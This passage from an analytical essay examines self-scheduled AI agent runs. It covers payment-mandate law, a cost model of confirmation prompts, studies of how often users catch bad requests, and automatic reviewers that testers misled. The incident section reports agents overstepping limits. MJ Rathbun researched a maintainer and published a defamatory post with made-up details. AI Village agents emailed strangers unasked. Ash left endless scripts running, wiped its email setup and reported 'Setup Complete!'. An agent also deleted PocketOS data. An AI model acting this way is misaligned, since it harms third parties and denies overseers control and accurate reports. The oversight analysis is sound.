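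Google's position is reasonable for a feed that the user chose, because each visit retrieves the same feed. It is much harder to defend for an agent that decides on day 10 to search a site its user has never heard of. The website's owner asked automated visitors to stay away but has no say in whether the visit counts as a user's.

### Purchases with the human absent

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025 with more than 60 other companies, uses *mandates*, digitally signed records of what the user has approved, which are meant to let merchants and banks check the user's consent. If the user is present, they sign a cart mandate listing the exact items and price. If they will be absent, they sign an intent mandate beforehand that describes what the agent may buy and sets limits, such as a maximum price and an expiry date. The agent can then complete a purchase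 once the conditions are met.

Another record, the payment mandate, goes to the card network and the bank that issued the card. It shows that an AI agent was involved and whether the human was present. A bank could use this to examine an unattended purchase more closely.

In that first version, "human not present" covers both a purchase at an hour the user set and one at an hour the agent chose, so the label doesn't show whether the agent scheduled the run itself. It also doesn't determine who initiated the payment under EU or US law. But a user who has to fill in an intent mandate is likely to think about limits that an instruction like "follow up as needed" leaves out, and a merchant can see those limits before accepting the order.

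### Consent, initiation and attribution

In many of these examples, one person consents to an act, another initiates it, and a third may be held responsible for it.

| Act | Who consents | Who initiates | Whose act or loss it becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct debit under EU law | Payer | Payee | The payer's, with a right to a refund |
| Lent debit card under Regulation E | Consumer, for some purchases | Person holding the card | The consumer's, until they notify the bank |
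| Automatic stock order under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act | Business, by setting the parameters | Program | The business's |
| Telemarketing call in the US | Person called | Telemarketer | The telemarketer's, and sometimes also the seller's |

The meaning of "initiate" also depends on what the rule is for. EU payment law uses the term to decide when a bank must check a customer's identity, so the initiator has to be a person or a company. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is meant to make automated contracts binding, and it can let a program initiate an action because a separate rule identifies the person responsible. We therefore can't apply one of these definitions to every self-scheduled run. For example, the same agent can initiate an order under contract law but can't initiate a transfer under Regulation E.

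### The invoice under two of these laws

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, as written, covers the letter to the client's manager if the user and the client had agreed to deal electronically, which a history of emailed invoices would suggest. The agent initiated the letter, since no individual reviewed it, but the letter is still attributable to the user because the agent was the user's tool. The letter's legal effect depends on the circumstances and on other law. The client can treat the accusation as coming from the user, even though the user consented only to reminders.

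Regulation E applies only if the agent makes a payment from a personal or household account. Suppose the user owes a plumber $1,200 for work at their home, gives an agent the password to their bank account and tells it to "pay as needed". On day 3, the agent schedules the payment for day 10. The user forgets about this and pays the plumber by hand on day 9. On day 10, the agent pays the plumber again.

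The user gets no benefit from the second payment, and under the agency rules discussed earlier, a human agent who had reason to know about the first payment would have lost the authority to make the second. But the user had willingly handed over the password and hadn't told the bank to stop accepting the agent's transfers, so the bank would have a strong argument that the payment wasn't unauthorized. The ten-day notice wouldn't help either, because this was a single payment, not a regular series. The user would probably have to ask the plumber for the money back.

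If the same thing had happened in the EU and the plumber had collected the second payment by direct debit in euros, the user could have reclaimed it from the bank within eight weeks without giving a reason. The user's carelessness and loss would have been the same, but they would have had a right to a refund because the plumber, rather than someone on the user's side, had initiated the payment.

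## Is confirming every trigger better than one blanket authorization?

If the bill-paying agent had asked before its day-10 payment, the user would probably have remembered paying the plumber the day before. Under *per-trigger confirmation*, the agent asks the user to approve each run just before it starts, while under a *blanket authorization*, the user approves all later runs of a kind once, in advance. Asking every time only helps if the user reads the question and is prepared to say no. Several recent studies have measured how often people do.

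### What the user knows when agreeing

At least three policies fall between these two. The user can approve each schedule when the agent creates it (day 3 in the invoice case). The agent can run freely but stop before any act that reaches other people or can't be undone. Or the harness can tell the user what is coming and go ahead unless they object in time. The table shows what the invoice user would know under each policy.

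| Policy | When the user decides | What the user knows then | If the user doesn't answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket authorization | Day 0 | The purpose | The letter goes out |
| Approving each schedule | Day 3 | The time and the stored prompt | Nothing is scheduled |
| Per-trigger confirmation | Day 10, before the run | The stored prompt, and that the client has paid | The run doesn't start |
| Confirming outward-facing or irreversible acts | Day 10, during the run | The recipient and the full text, and that the client has paid | The letter waits |
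| Notice with time to veto | Before the deadline in the notice | Whatever the notice contains | The letter goes out |

With per-trigger confirmation, the harness requests approval before the model has done any work, so there is no letter to show the user yet. If the stored prompt is as vague as "continue with the invoice", a user who had noticed the payment would still say no, but anyone else would be guessing. Requesting approval just before the letter is sent avoids this problem, because the user can then be shown the letter.

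Approval on day 3 would have worked for a different reason. The user would have seen a plan to write to the client's manager and could have rejected it to protect the relationship. The payment was still six days away, so it couldn't have been a reason to reject the plan.

### A simple cost model

A rough calculation shows when asking is worth the trouble. The figures here are invented for illustration. Suppose an agent will make *N* runs, each with a chance *p* of doing harm that costs the user *L*. Each confirmation takes up attention worth *c*, and the user catches a harmful run with probability *d*. The expected costs are:

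- Blanket authorization: *NpL*
- Per-trigger confirmation: *Nc* + *NpL*(1 − *d*)

If each of *N* runs has a probability *p* of causing a loss *L*, and a person who spends attention worth *c* on confirming a run has a probability *d* of catching a bad one, then confirming every trigger adds *Nc* in attention and prevents *NpLd* in losses. It is therefore better than one blanket authorization when *d* is greater than *c*/(*pL*), regardless of the number of runs.

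If an agent schedules 40 runs, each with a 2% chance of causing a $500 loss, blanket authorization has an expected cost of 40 × 0.02 × $500 = $400. Confirming every run adds $40 if each confirmation takes $1 worth of the user's attention, but it avoids the losses from harmful runs the user catches. If the user catches half of them, the expected total is $40 + $200 = $240. If the user catches only 5%, it is $40 + $380 = $420. Confirmation is better only when the user catches more than 10% of harmful runs.

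Suppose that 10 of the 40 runs carry 90% of the expected loss, because only those runs contact anyone new. Confirming only those 10 costs $10 in attention. If the user catches half the losses in them, $180 in losses remains from the confirmed runs and $40 from the others, which brings the total cost, including attention, to $230. That is slightly less than the cost of confirming everything, and it interrupts the user a quarter as often.

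Whether confirming is worthwhile depends heavily on how much a run could lose. If the worst a run can do is annoy someone at a cost of $20, the break-even value of *d* is 2.5. Because *d* is a probability and can't exceed 1, confirming would waste even a perfectly attentive user's time. If a run could cost $5,000, catching 1% of the harmful runs would be enough to justify confirming. A single rule for every trigger therefore can't suit both the invoice agent's reminders and its letter to the manager.

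The model also counts only the user's loss, although the client's manager was affected too. It ignores useful runs that a user wrongly refuses and runs that stall because the user is on holiday. Those stalled runs are the main argument for notice with a veto. If the user reads half of the notices and catches half of the harmful runs among those, notice costs $320 in this example, more than confirmation but less than a blanket authorization, and no reminder is held up.

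The most doubtful assumption is that *d* stays the same however often the agent asks.

### How often people catch a bad request

People most often quote the approval rate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of the coding agent's permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the rate at 97%. Neither rate is *d*, because a careful user would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

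Measuring *d* requires planting a bad request and seeing who refuses it. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

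The testers had no code of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic also published the result when it announced that an automatic reviewer would replace most of these prompts, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. But the drop from 17% to 5% was measured among testers under the same conditions, and neither problem explains it very well. In the cost model, that drop turns confirmation from a modest saving into a loss.

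Two smaller studies found much higher rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. Some of the seven were hardly harmful, though, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone allowed.

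Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much the wording of the prompt matters. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. With a conventional prompt that briefly described the next step, people approved 55% of the unsafe requests. A second version quoted the user's original restriction, showed the exact action and stated what it would lead to, given the agent's earlier steps. With that version, people approved 24.2% of the unsafe requests, and the median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16.

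Most of that improvement came from giving people the facts at all. A plain chronological log of the same facts reduced unsafe approvals to 32.5%, and the further drop from organizing the facts could be due to chance. People also refused more of the harmless requests, 14.2% compared with 8.3%.

The last column of the table puts each result into the 40-run example, with attention still at $1 per confirmation. Blanket authorization costs $400.

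| Study and prompt | Bad requests | Share caught | Cost of confirming all 40 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, after 50 or more prompts | One per session | About 5% | $420 |
| Anthropic, all testers | One per session | 13.6% | $386 |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 6 of 12 | 45% | $260 |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | $202 |
| Hossain and colleagues, prompt stating the consequence | 6 of 12 | 75.8% | $137 |

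If the longer prompt doubles the cost of attention to $2, the last row rises to $177 and is still the cheapest.

People seem to catch far more bad requests when those requests are common and prompts are few. The studies also differ in what people had to judge, and a lounge pass is easier to judge than a shell command. An ordinary user sees many harmless requests for each harmful one, so the top two rows are probably closer to daily use of a coding agent. I expect the catch rate for the invoice agent to fall somewhere in between, since a letter to a named person is easy to understand and the agent would ask only a few times a month.

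This makes the case for confirming fewer runs stronger than it first appeared in the model. If the user sees only the 10 riskiest runs and catches 17% of the harmful ones, the total cost is $349. Confirming all 40 and catching 13.6% costs $386.

### When users turn the prompts off

Per-trigger confirmation can also turn into blanket authorization without anyone planning it. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

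*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 cases, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. All the reports describe failures, so we can't use them to estimate how often automatic approval goes well.

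Repeated approval does not show that users' trust is growing. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that people may keep approving out of habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving. It also asks what a refusal achieves when the agent can look for another way to the same goal. The cost model assumes that a run the user catches does no harm, but an agent refused permission to write to the client's manager might write to the manager's assistant instead.

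Standing rules are meant to reduce the number of prompts, but one group in Yan's study mostly chose to be prompted. Before the day began, they set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, putting off the decision when they could have given blanket permission or a blanket refusal.

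The group that set rules in advance blocked only 39.6% of the actions beyond the task, a smaller share than the people who reviewed every action one by one. Of the 148 such actions that went ahead, participants had personally approved 133. The reason isn't clear, but they may have felt that setting the rules had already dealt with the risk. Yan assigned some later recruits directly to this group, so the comparison isn't fully randomized. Still, the result casts doubt on the idea that advance rules alone will keep an agent within bounds.

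### Automatic reviewers

Another way to handle the large number of approval prompts is to use an automatic reviewer, like the one that decides on approvals in Claude's cloud tasks. Anthropic's reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool requests, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve a request.

Anthropic tested it on three sets of actions. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool requests by employees and missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. The 17% miss rate mentioned earlier comes from the third set, 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than an employee wanted, and which the employee had refused or someone had flagged afterward. That is about nine misses. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

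For scheduled runs, the reason for the misses matters more than the exact rate. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly decided that something the user had said covered the action. For example, it accepted "clean up the PR" as consent to overwrite the code's history. A blanket authorization such as "follow up as needed" could easily lead to the same mistake.

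Anthropic instructs the reviewer to treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. Applied consistently, that rule would stop the letter to the manager. But the reviewer doesn't see the results of the agent's tools. If the agent had looked up the payment and then written the letter anyway, the reviewer would have seen the user's four words and the letter, with no sign that the client had paid.

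Anthropic also describes a precaution that would suit self-scheduled runs. When one agent hands work to another, the reviewer checks the instruction before the second agent receives it, because afterward it would look like a user's message. The invoice agent's own note looks like one on day 10, so the reviewer should check it on day 3, while the harness can still identify the agent as its author.

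In the experiment with planted commands, the automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the commands that the testers saw, while the testers blocked 13.6%. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded these sessions and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic reviewer. This second comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode, possibly based on the work they were doing.

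Similarly, OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that reviews any action outside Codex's sandbox. In the paper's illustration, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox and run without review. The reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and refuses seven. Codex finds a safer route for four of the refused actions and stops to ask the user about the other three, whereas with manual approval it would have stopped 720 times.

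The reviewer refused 90.3% of test cases in which an agent overreached. These cases were synthetic because dangerous actions are rare in OpenAI's own traffic. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and that it has no access to what happens inside the sandbox.

A reviewer that caught 83% of harmful runs while requiring almost no human attention would bring the cost in the 40-run example down to about $68, but only if it could detect the kind of harm involved. Both companies tuned their reviewers to stop things like deleted data and leaked secrets, so they may not catch a true but tactless letter to a good client. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

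### How well old consent predicts present wishes

Relying on a blanket authorization means assuming that the user still wants on day 10 what they agreed to on day 0. Researchers have tested a version of this assumption on phones, where people gave apps permission once and the apps used it for months.

Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, gave 36 people modified phones for a week. Apps made 60% of their requests for protected resources while the screen was off. Participants who were later shown examples said they would have blocked 29% of requests from an app they could see and 43% of those from an app running out of sight. They would have blocked about half of the requests made with the screen off, the closest parallel to an unattended run, though that difference could be due to chance. Asking every time would also have been impractical, since apps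 requested the most sensitive permissions about 213 times an hour.

*The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, by Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, describes a larger study that followed 131 people in 2016. About once a day, the phone asked whether the user would have allowed something an app had just done. The researchers then compared the answers with the decisions that different policies would have produced.

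Permission at installation, which works like a blanket authorization, matched people's answers only 25% of the time. Asking the first time an app requested a certain kind of data, and then reusing the answer, matched about 84% of the time. The first answer predicted later ones 93% of the time for the slightly over half of participants who allowed nearly everything or refused nearly everything, but only about 64% of the time for the rest, who decided case by case. A model that learned from each person's earlier answers and from the circumstances was right 96.8% of the time overall.

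The difference between the two groups probably carries over to agents, even though an app reading a phone's location isn't much like an agent writing a letter, and the participants were judging requests that their answers couldn't affect. Asking again adds nothing for a user who always says yes, but if a user's answer depends on the situation, an approval from day 3 is a poor guide to day 10, especially if the client has paid in the meantime.

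### Stepping in, and knowing when to ask

Some people supervise agents without approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, without approving every action.

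That argument is persuasive for someone at the screen. Users can't interrupt a run they don't know is happening, so for self-scheduled work the argument holds only if the harness notifies them first. In the invoice case, the harness had a week to do that.

In the same study's sample of nearly a million tool requests through Anthropic's developer interface, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer. That figure relies on Claude's own classifications. About half of the requests also came from software work, so the share would be higher for an agent that only handles correspondence. Still, the figure suggests that requiring confirmation only for irreversible actions wouldn't give most users too many prompts.

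Another option is to let the agent decide when to ask. Claude Code does this to some extent. Anthropic found that it stops for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but it is harder to establish whether it stops at the right moments.

*ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested a related skill: judging from a person's recent computer activity whether they need help at that moment. The researchers recorded more than 500 hours of real computer use, mostly by students, and deliberately picked moments that were hard to tell apart. The best model without extra training scored the 64.4% mentioned earlier. It stepped in at 81% of the moments when the person wanted help, but about 39% of its interventions came when they didn't. A small model trained on 741 real examples scored higher, at 74.0%.

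These models were already old by late 2026, and *HALO* (2026) lists several newer tests of the same kind. Offering help at a desk is also different from starting a run a week later to chase an invoice. The gain from so few real examples is the more useful result here because it suggests that good timing depends on data about how people behave, which an agent has little of after working for a user for three days.

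The best policy for the invoice agent falls between confirming every trigger and giving one blanket authorization. Reminders to the original contact can go out under the consent from day 0, as long as the harness checks for payment first. A plan that adds a new recipient or a new kind of message should go to the user when the agent schedules it. The agent should send the letter only if the user approves it on day 10, in response to a prompt that shows when the agent last checked whether the client had paid.

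### Does an unread click start a run?

Suppose the harness had prompted the user to confirm the run on day 10, and the user had clicked "yes" without reading. That click would satisfy the immediate-trigger criterion, but the user would not have decided whether the run should happen, just as a security guard who raises the barrier for every car doesn't decide who gets in.

We can tell a decision from a reflex by asking whether the user would also have approved a prompt describing a run they didn't want. If so, the content of the prompt made no difference, and the click did no more than a timer would have done. The planted-command experiment tested roughly this with 1,053 people. We can therefore use *d* both in the cost model, to judge whether asking is worthwhile, and here, to judge how far the approvals are decisions.

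The measure of choice used earlier leads to the same conclusion. A yes-or-no answer from someone who approves 97% of requests carries at most about 0.19 bits, compared with about 7.4 bits for the invoice agent's own choices.

Someone who approves a prompt without reading it has still given permission, and is often responsible for the result, just as someone who signs a lease unread owes the rent. If the prompt plainly said "write to the client's manager", the agent had good reason to take the click as consent, and the user can't easily complain that it went ahead, but this doesn't show that the user chose to have the letter written.

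A click is different when the user has read the prompt first. If a manager reads and signs a letter that an assistant drafted, the manager has sent it, even if the assistant had the idea and picked the day. I think a run is likewise human-initiated in a real sense if the user reads and approves the agent's plan on day 10, even though the agent chose the time and task. Confirming each trigger can make a self-scheduled run the user's own, but only when the prompt describes what will happen and the user understands it.

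### Can a reviewer's approval stand in for the user's?

An automated check can often replace a person's confirmation for preventing damage, and it did far better than people on the planted commands. The phone study's model also predicted people's answers correctly 96.8% of the time, but correctly predicting that someone would agree doesn't amount to getting their consent, so the system would still have to ask.

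A user can, however, let someone else decide. If a company director tells an accounts clerk to approve any bill that matches a purchase order, each payment the clerk approves has the director's permission. Someone who turns on an automatic reviewer, knowing roughly what it checks, has done something similar. The reviewer's approval applies permission the user gave earlier but can't extend it. If "follow up as needed" didn't cover the letter to the manager, the letter is still unauthorized after the reviewer approves it.

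The comparison with the clerk also assumes that the user chose the reviewer. Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's paid plans have used the automatic reviewer unless the user had already set a different default. If a user never looked at that setting, Anthropic chose the reviewer for them, and the reviewer's approval is even less the user's own.

The reviewer's approval doesn't make the run human-initiated either, because the reviewer is a second model. The harness calls it in the middle of a run, after the timer has fired and the first model has decided what to do. If the reviewer approves the day-10 letter, the last human input is still the message from day 0.

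## What happened when agents working unattended did harm?

Unlike the log of the invented invoice agent, records of real incidents rarely show who set the time of every run. Agents working unattended have done harm in public, but as of late 2026 very few well-documented cases involve an agent that managed its own schedule. In the best-known one, from February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on a volunteer programmer who had turned down its code. Even there, the evidence doesn't prove that the agent chose the time of the harmful run.

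### MJ Rathbun

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing graphs, which has about 130 million downloads a month. In his blog post *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), reprinted by the AI Incident Database, he describes how an AI agent proposed a change to the library. Matplotlib requires that a human who understands the change be involved in any new code, so rejecting the proposal was routine.

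The agent's operator came forward anonymously some days later. Shambaugh quotes the operator's statement in a follow-up that the AI Incident Database also carries. According to the statement, the operator told the agent to act as an autonomous scientific coder, finding and fixing bugs in scientific open-source projects and opening pull requests. The operator told it to create scheduled reminders to check its GitHub mentions, look for projects, submit code and respond to issues. It was to set up such reminders for "almost everything and to manage those itself". The operator also told it to blog often about its work, so that the operator could read the blog instead of getting messages.

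The agent did bring some matters back to the operator. When it reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator also wrote "respond how you want". The operator could have used these reports to decide on each reply, but told the agent to stop asking.

A file named SOUL.md described MJ Rathbun's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down", but also "Don't be an asshole". The agent ran on OpenClaw, which lets an agent edit this file, and the operator doesn't know when some of the combative lines appeared. The agent may therefore have written part of its own standing instructions, much as the invoice agent wrote its own stored prompt.

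After Shambaugh closed the request, the agent researched his past contributions and personal information. It then published a post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice against AI, attributed his decision to insecurity, and included some made-up details. The maintainers had in fact reserved that task for beginners, and they later decided the change wasn't worth making.

It is uncertain whether the agent had scheduled the run that produced the post. On The Shamblog, his own site, Shambaugh analyzes the agent's GitHub activity, which continued at regular intervals for 59 hours, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. The attack came eight hours in. A person could hardly have kept that up by hand, and the regularity suggests a timer, but GitHub's records don't show what started the run. It could have been a reminder the agent had set, OpenClaw's half-hourly heartbeat, or a message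 from the operator. Even if it was a reminder, the operator had told the agent to set reminders and had listed what they should cover. The agent would then have chosen the time and decided to attack, while following the operator's instruction to check for comments.

The operator denies having ordered the post or read it beforehand. One line of the operator's statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but it comes between two denials, so the operator probably left out a "not". The agent commented on GitHub that the operator's guidance came only after the incident. That is weak evidence, because the agent also claimed in that comment to have deployed itself.

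Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. The agent published long posts faster than a person could have researched and written them, which is evidence that a machine wrote them. The speed doesn't rule out an instruction from the operator, who could have messaged the agent at any point in the 59 hours.

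The post damaged Shambaugh's reputation, at least for a while, and he spent hours that day writing a reply. In another post in the AI Incident Database, he estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, generally where someone had linked directly to its blog. The news site Ars Technica then published an article about the incident with invented quotations attributed to him, and later admitted that an AI tool had generated them.

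Nobody has taken responsibility for the attack under their own name. The AI Incident Database lists the deployer as unknown. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's conditional apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." When the agent reported the bad reaction, the operator told it to "act more professional" and left it running for six days after the attack. The agent also published an apology. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the agent's GitHub account then became inactive.

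### The email to Rob Pike

AI Village is a public experiment in which a nonprofit called Sage gives several AI agents computers, email accounts and a group chat, and runs them for hours every day. The organizers set a goal, and the agents work out how to pursue it. The goal for Christmas Day 2025 was "Do random acts of kindness." An agent running Claude Opus 4.5 decided to thank famous programmers by email. One of them was Rob Pike, who co-created the programming language Go. The agent found his address in the public records of a code change.

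In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reconstructed the next six minutes from the experiment's published logs. Three times, the session ended before the agent had finished the email, and each time the agent noted that it was "Starting another session now" and continued. It sent the email at 18:43 UTC and began looking for its next recipient.

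The agent scheduled its own runs only in a very limited sense. It decided to continue immediately, in pursuit of the organizers' current goal, and nothing relevant was likely to change between sessions.

The harm was limited, since one unwanted email takes little time to delete, but Pike was furious. The agent had written to two other well-known programmers in the previous half hour. In its own summary, quoted by the open-source news site It's FOSS, AI Village said the agents interpreted the goal as "send hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers". Two programmers besides Pike complained.

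Unlike MJ Rathbun's operator, the organizers answered publicly and by name, in a reply Gizmodo called "breezy". Adam Binksmith, who co-created AI Village, said they had now told the agents not to send unsolicited email. He said the agents had email accounts because the project tests how well they perform real tasks, such as running a store or organizing an event. He thought the emails would waste very little of people's time, but conceded that the new instruction should probably have come earlier, when the agents began emailing organizations as part of a goal to reduce poverty.

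The organizers had a warning beforehand. In November they described how their agents had sent about 300 emails to charities and game journalists in two weeks. Most of the emails contained errors, and the agents had invented most of the addresses.

Willison objects less to the errors than to agents sending unsolicited email to real people without human review. He thinks only a person should decide to take up a stranger's time. He also criticizes the signature "Claude Opus 4.5", because some people blamed Anthropic, which had no part in running the experiment.

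Binksmith's explanation justifies giving the agents email accounts, but not the failure to review messages to strangers. A review step would have slowed the experiment without ending it. Willison accepts that technical limits alone wouldn't have been enough, since an agent with free use of a computer could open another email account elsewhere. After the complaints, the agents prototyped an opt-in system.

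### Six agents in a laboratory

*Agents of Chaos* provides a more detailed record because the researchers set out to make agents fail. Over two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers probed six OpenClaw agents. Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine and could send email, run commands and chat on the messaging service Discord. Four used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers wanted to establish which failures can happen, so their eleven case studies don't measure how often they do.

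Self-scheduling seems to have been rare at the time. The agents in the study could have written themselves a list of steps, set timers and worked through the list alone, but they almost never did this without explicit instructions and usually asked their owners for direction instead. This may be partly because scheduled tasks often failed to fire early in the study, but the researchers saw no change after fixing the setup. However, these were models from early 2026, and they had no prompt to create follow-up tasks for themselves, like the one for Codex's Persistent mode.

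The agents started open-ended work when a request implied keeping watch. Someone who didn't own the agent Ash asked it to check its files until nothing had changed, and Ash stopped after about three minutes. The same person then asked it to record the time of its last check in a file and monitor whether that file went out of date. Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported "Setup Complete!" When the person asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly described the waste and confusion, but it left both scripts running and offered to build a larger version.

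Only the first request specified when to stop, which probably explains the difference, although the researchers describe only one trial of each. The scripts were ordinary software running in the background, so they weren't self-scheduled runs in the strict sense.

Another test came closer. The same person told Ash and a second agent, Flux, to answer each other's messages with a comment and a follow-up question. They continued for at least nine days, used about 60,000 tokens, and designed an unrequested protocol for coordinating agents. A human had asked for the exchange, but Flux chose to check for Ash's messages with a scheduled job that had no end date.

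The exchange cost very little. *Springdrift*'s default limit of 500,000 tokens an hour would not have stopped it, because the agents used far less than that in nine days. The more serious problem was that someone with no authority over the agents could leave them working indefinitely at the owner's expense.

The researchers had designed these tests after an accident in which two agents seemed to be replying to each other endlessly. Their owner, who had been watching, thought the agents were sustaining the conversation on their own, panicked, and took one of them down. In fact, a user had been stepping in every few messages to keep the conversation going.

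The researchers conclude that responsibility for such failures is "neither clearly attributable nor enforceable under current designs", and leave open whether it belongs to the owner, the person who triggered the behavior or the organization that deployed the agent. They ask developers and deployers to state what human oversight exists and what it can plausibly achieve. They think the agents couldn't reliably recognize when a task was beyond their abilities and called for deferring to their owner.

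### Harm in runs that people started

An agent can go beyond its task even in a run it didn't schedule. In April 2026, during a run that a person had started, a coding agent deleted data belonging to the software company PocketOS, though its task didn't call for the deletion.

*Agents of Chaos* describes a similar failure in which a person was present throughout. A researcher emailed a fictional password to Ash, an agent that belonged to someone else, asked it to keep the secret, and then pressed it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it suggested resetting the whole account. The researcher approved, and approved again when Ash asked a second time. Ash then wiped its email setup, and its owner had to reinstall it by hand. The email with the password was still on the provider's server.

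A human message started that run, and Ash asked for confirmation before a drastic act, as a cautious policy would require. This didn't protect the owner because Ash asked someone else. The same could happen in a self-scheduled run if the harness sends the agent's question to whoever messaged the agent last.

### What self-scheduling adds

MJ Rathbun's operator didn't have to wait for results, because reminders kept the agent finding work and it reported on that work afterward on its blog. By the operator's account, nobody reviewed the attack before it went online, so the operator could learn of it only once it was public. The operator had also switched between models from several providers, which kept any single company from seeing everything the agent was doing. The agent's stretch of activity lasted another 51 hours after it published the post.

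A complete log doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice in time. AI Village publishes what its agents do, so Willison could reconstruct the email to Pike almost to the second, but nobody intervened during those six minutes. More time doesn't guarantee it either, since Ash and Flux exchanged messages for over a week before the owner stepped in.

None of these incidents shows an agent doing harm because it acted on outdated information, which was the invoice agent's mistake. MJ Rathbun was reacting to a recent rejection, and the email to Pike didn't depend on anything that had changed. Flux's scheduled job is the closest case, because it would have kept checking for messages even if nobody wanted the conversation any longer. Outdated information is still a plausible danger for an agent that plans a week ahead.

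Missing records may be one reason so few cases of harmful self-scheduling are known. A reader helped Shambaugh analyze MJ Rathbun's activity, and several news outlets covered the story, but it is still unclear what woke the agent before it wrote the post. The operator had told the agent to manage its own reminders, so a list of them probably existed on the operator's virtual machine, but Shambaugh only had logs of what the agent did on GitHub.

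## How should responsibility be divided among user, developer and the agent's own choice?

In the invoice case, unlike MJ Rathbun's, we know who wrote every prompt and when the payment arrived. People who accept those facts could still disagree about who deserves blame for the letter to the client's manager. This is a moral question, and its answer may differ from a court's decision about who pays.

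The shares of blame don't have to add up to 100%. If a speeding driver hits someone partly because a garage botched the brakes, the garage's fault doesn't reduce the driver's.

### The case against each of them

The user set the goal, worded it vaguely, stood to gain from the work and could have checked on it. Standing to gain is a reason to bear some of the loss when things go wrong, but hardly a reason for blame, since nearly everyone who delegates hopes to benefit. The vague wording is also a weak reason for blame, because delegating would be pointless if users had to plan every step. Failing to check is a stronger reason. The user probably knew on day 9 that the money had arrived, and one message to the agent would have prevented the letter. But users will send that message only if they remember that the agent may still be working.

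The developer built the scheduling tool, chose its defaults and trained the model whose judgment failed, though one company may have built the harness and another trained the model. The first could have made the harness check for payment before sending any message about money owed, and the second could have taught the model to check before accusing anyone. Either change would have protected every user. The user had only one real client to try the agent on, but the developer could have tested it on thousands of invented invoices before selling it.

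The agent, not the user or any engineer, decided to send a letter to that manager on day 10. If a human assistant had written the letter, we would blame the assistant first.

### Does the agent's choice break the chain?

If we blame a human assistant first, that may be because the assistant's choice came between the employer's instruction and the harm. The legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré made this idea a rule, which du Bois-Pedain (2021) quotes and criticizes in *Novus Actus and Beyond*. Under this rule, a "free, deliberate, and informed intervention of a second person" normally relieves the first person of criminal responsibility, provided the second person means to exploit the situation and isn't acting together with the first. For example, someone who hands a drug to an adult hasn't caused that adult to inject it.

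In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, Honoré gives a reason for limiting the responsibility of people who make an outcome possible. Without a limit, a student's success in an exam would belong equally to the parents, teachers and doctors who made it possible, and nobody could call an achievement or a failure their own.

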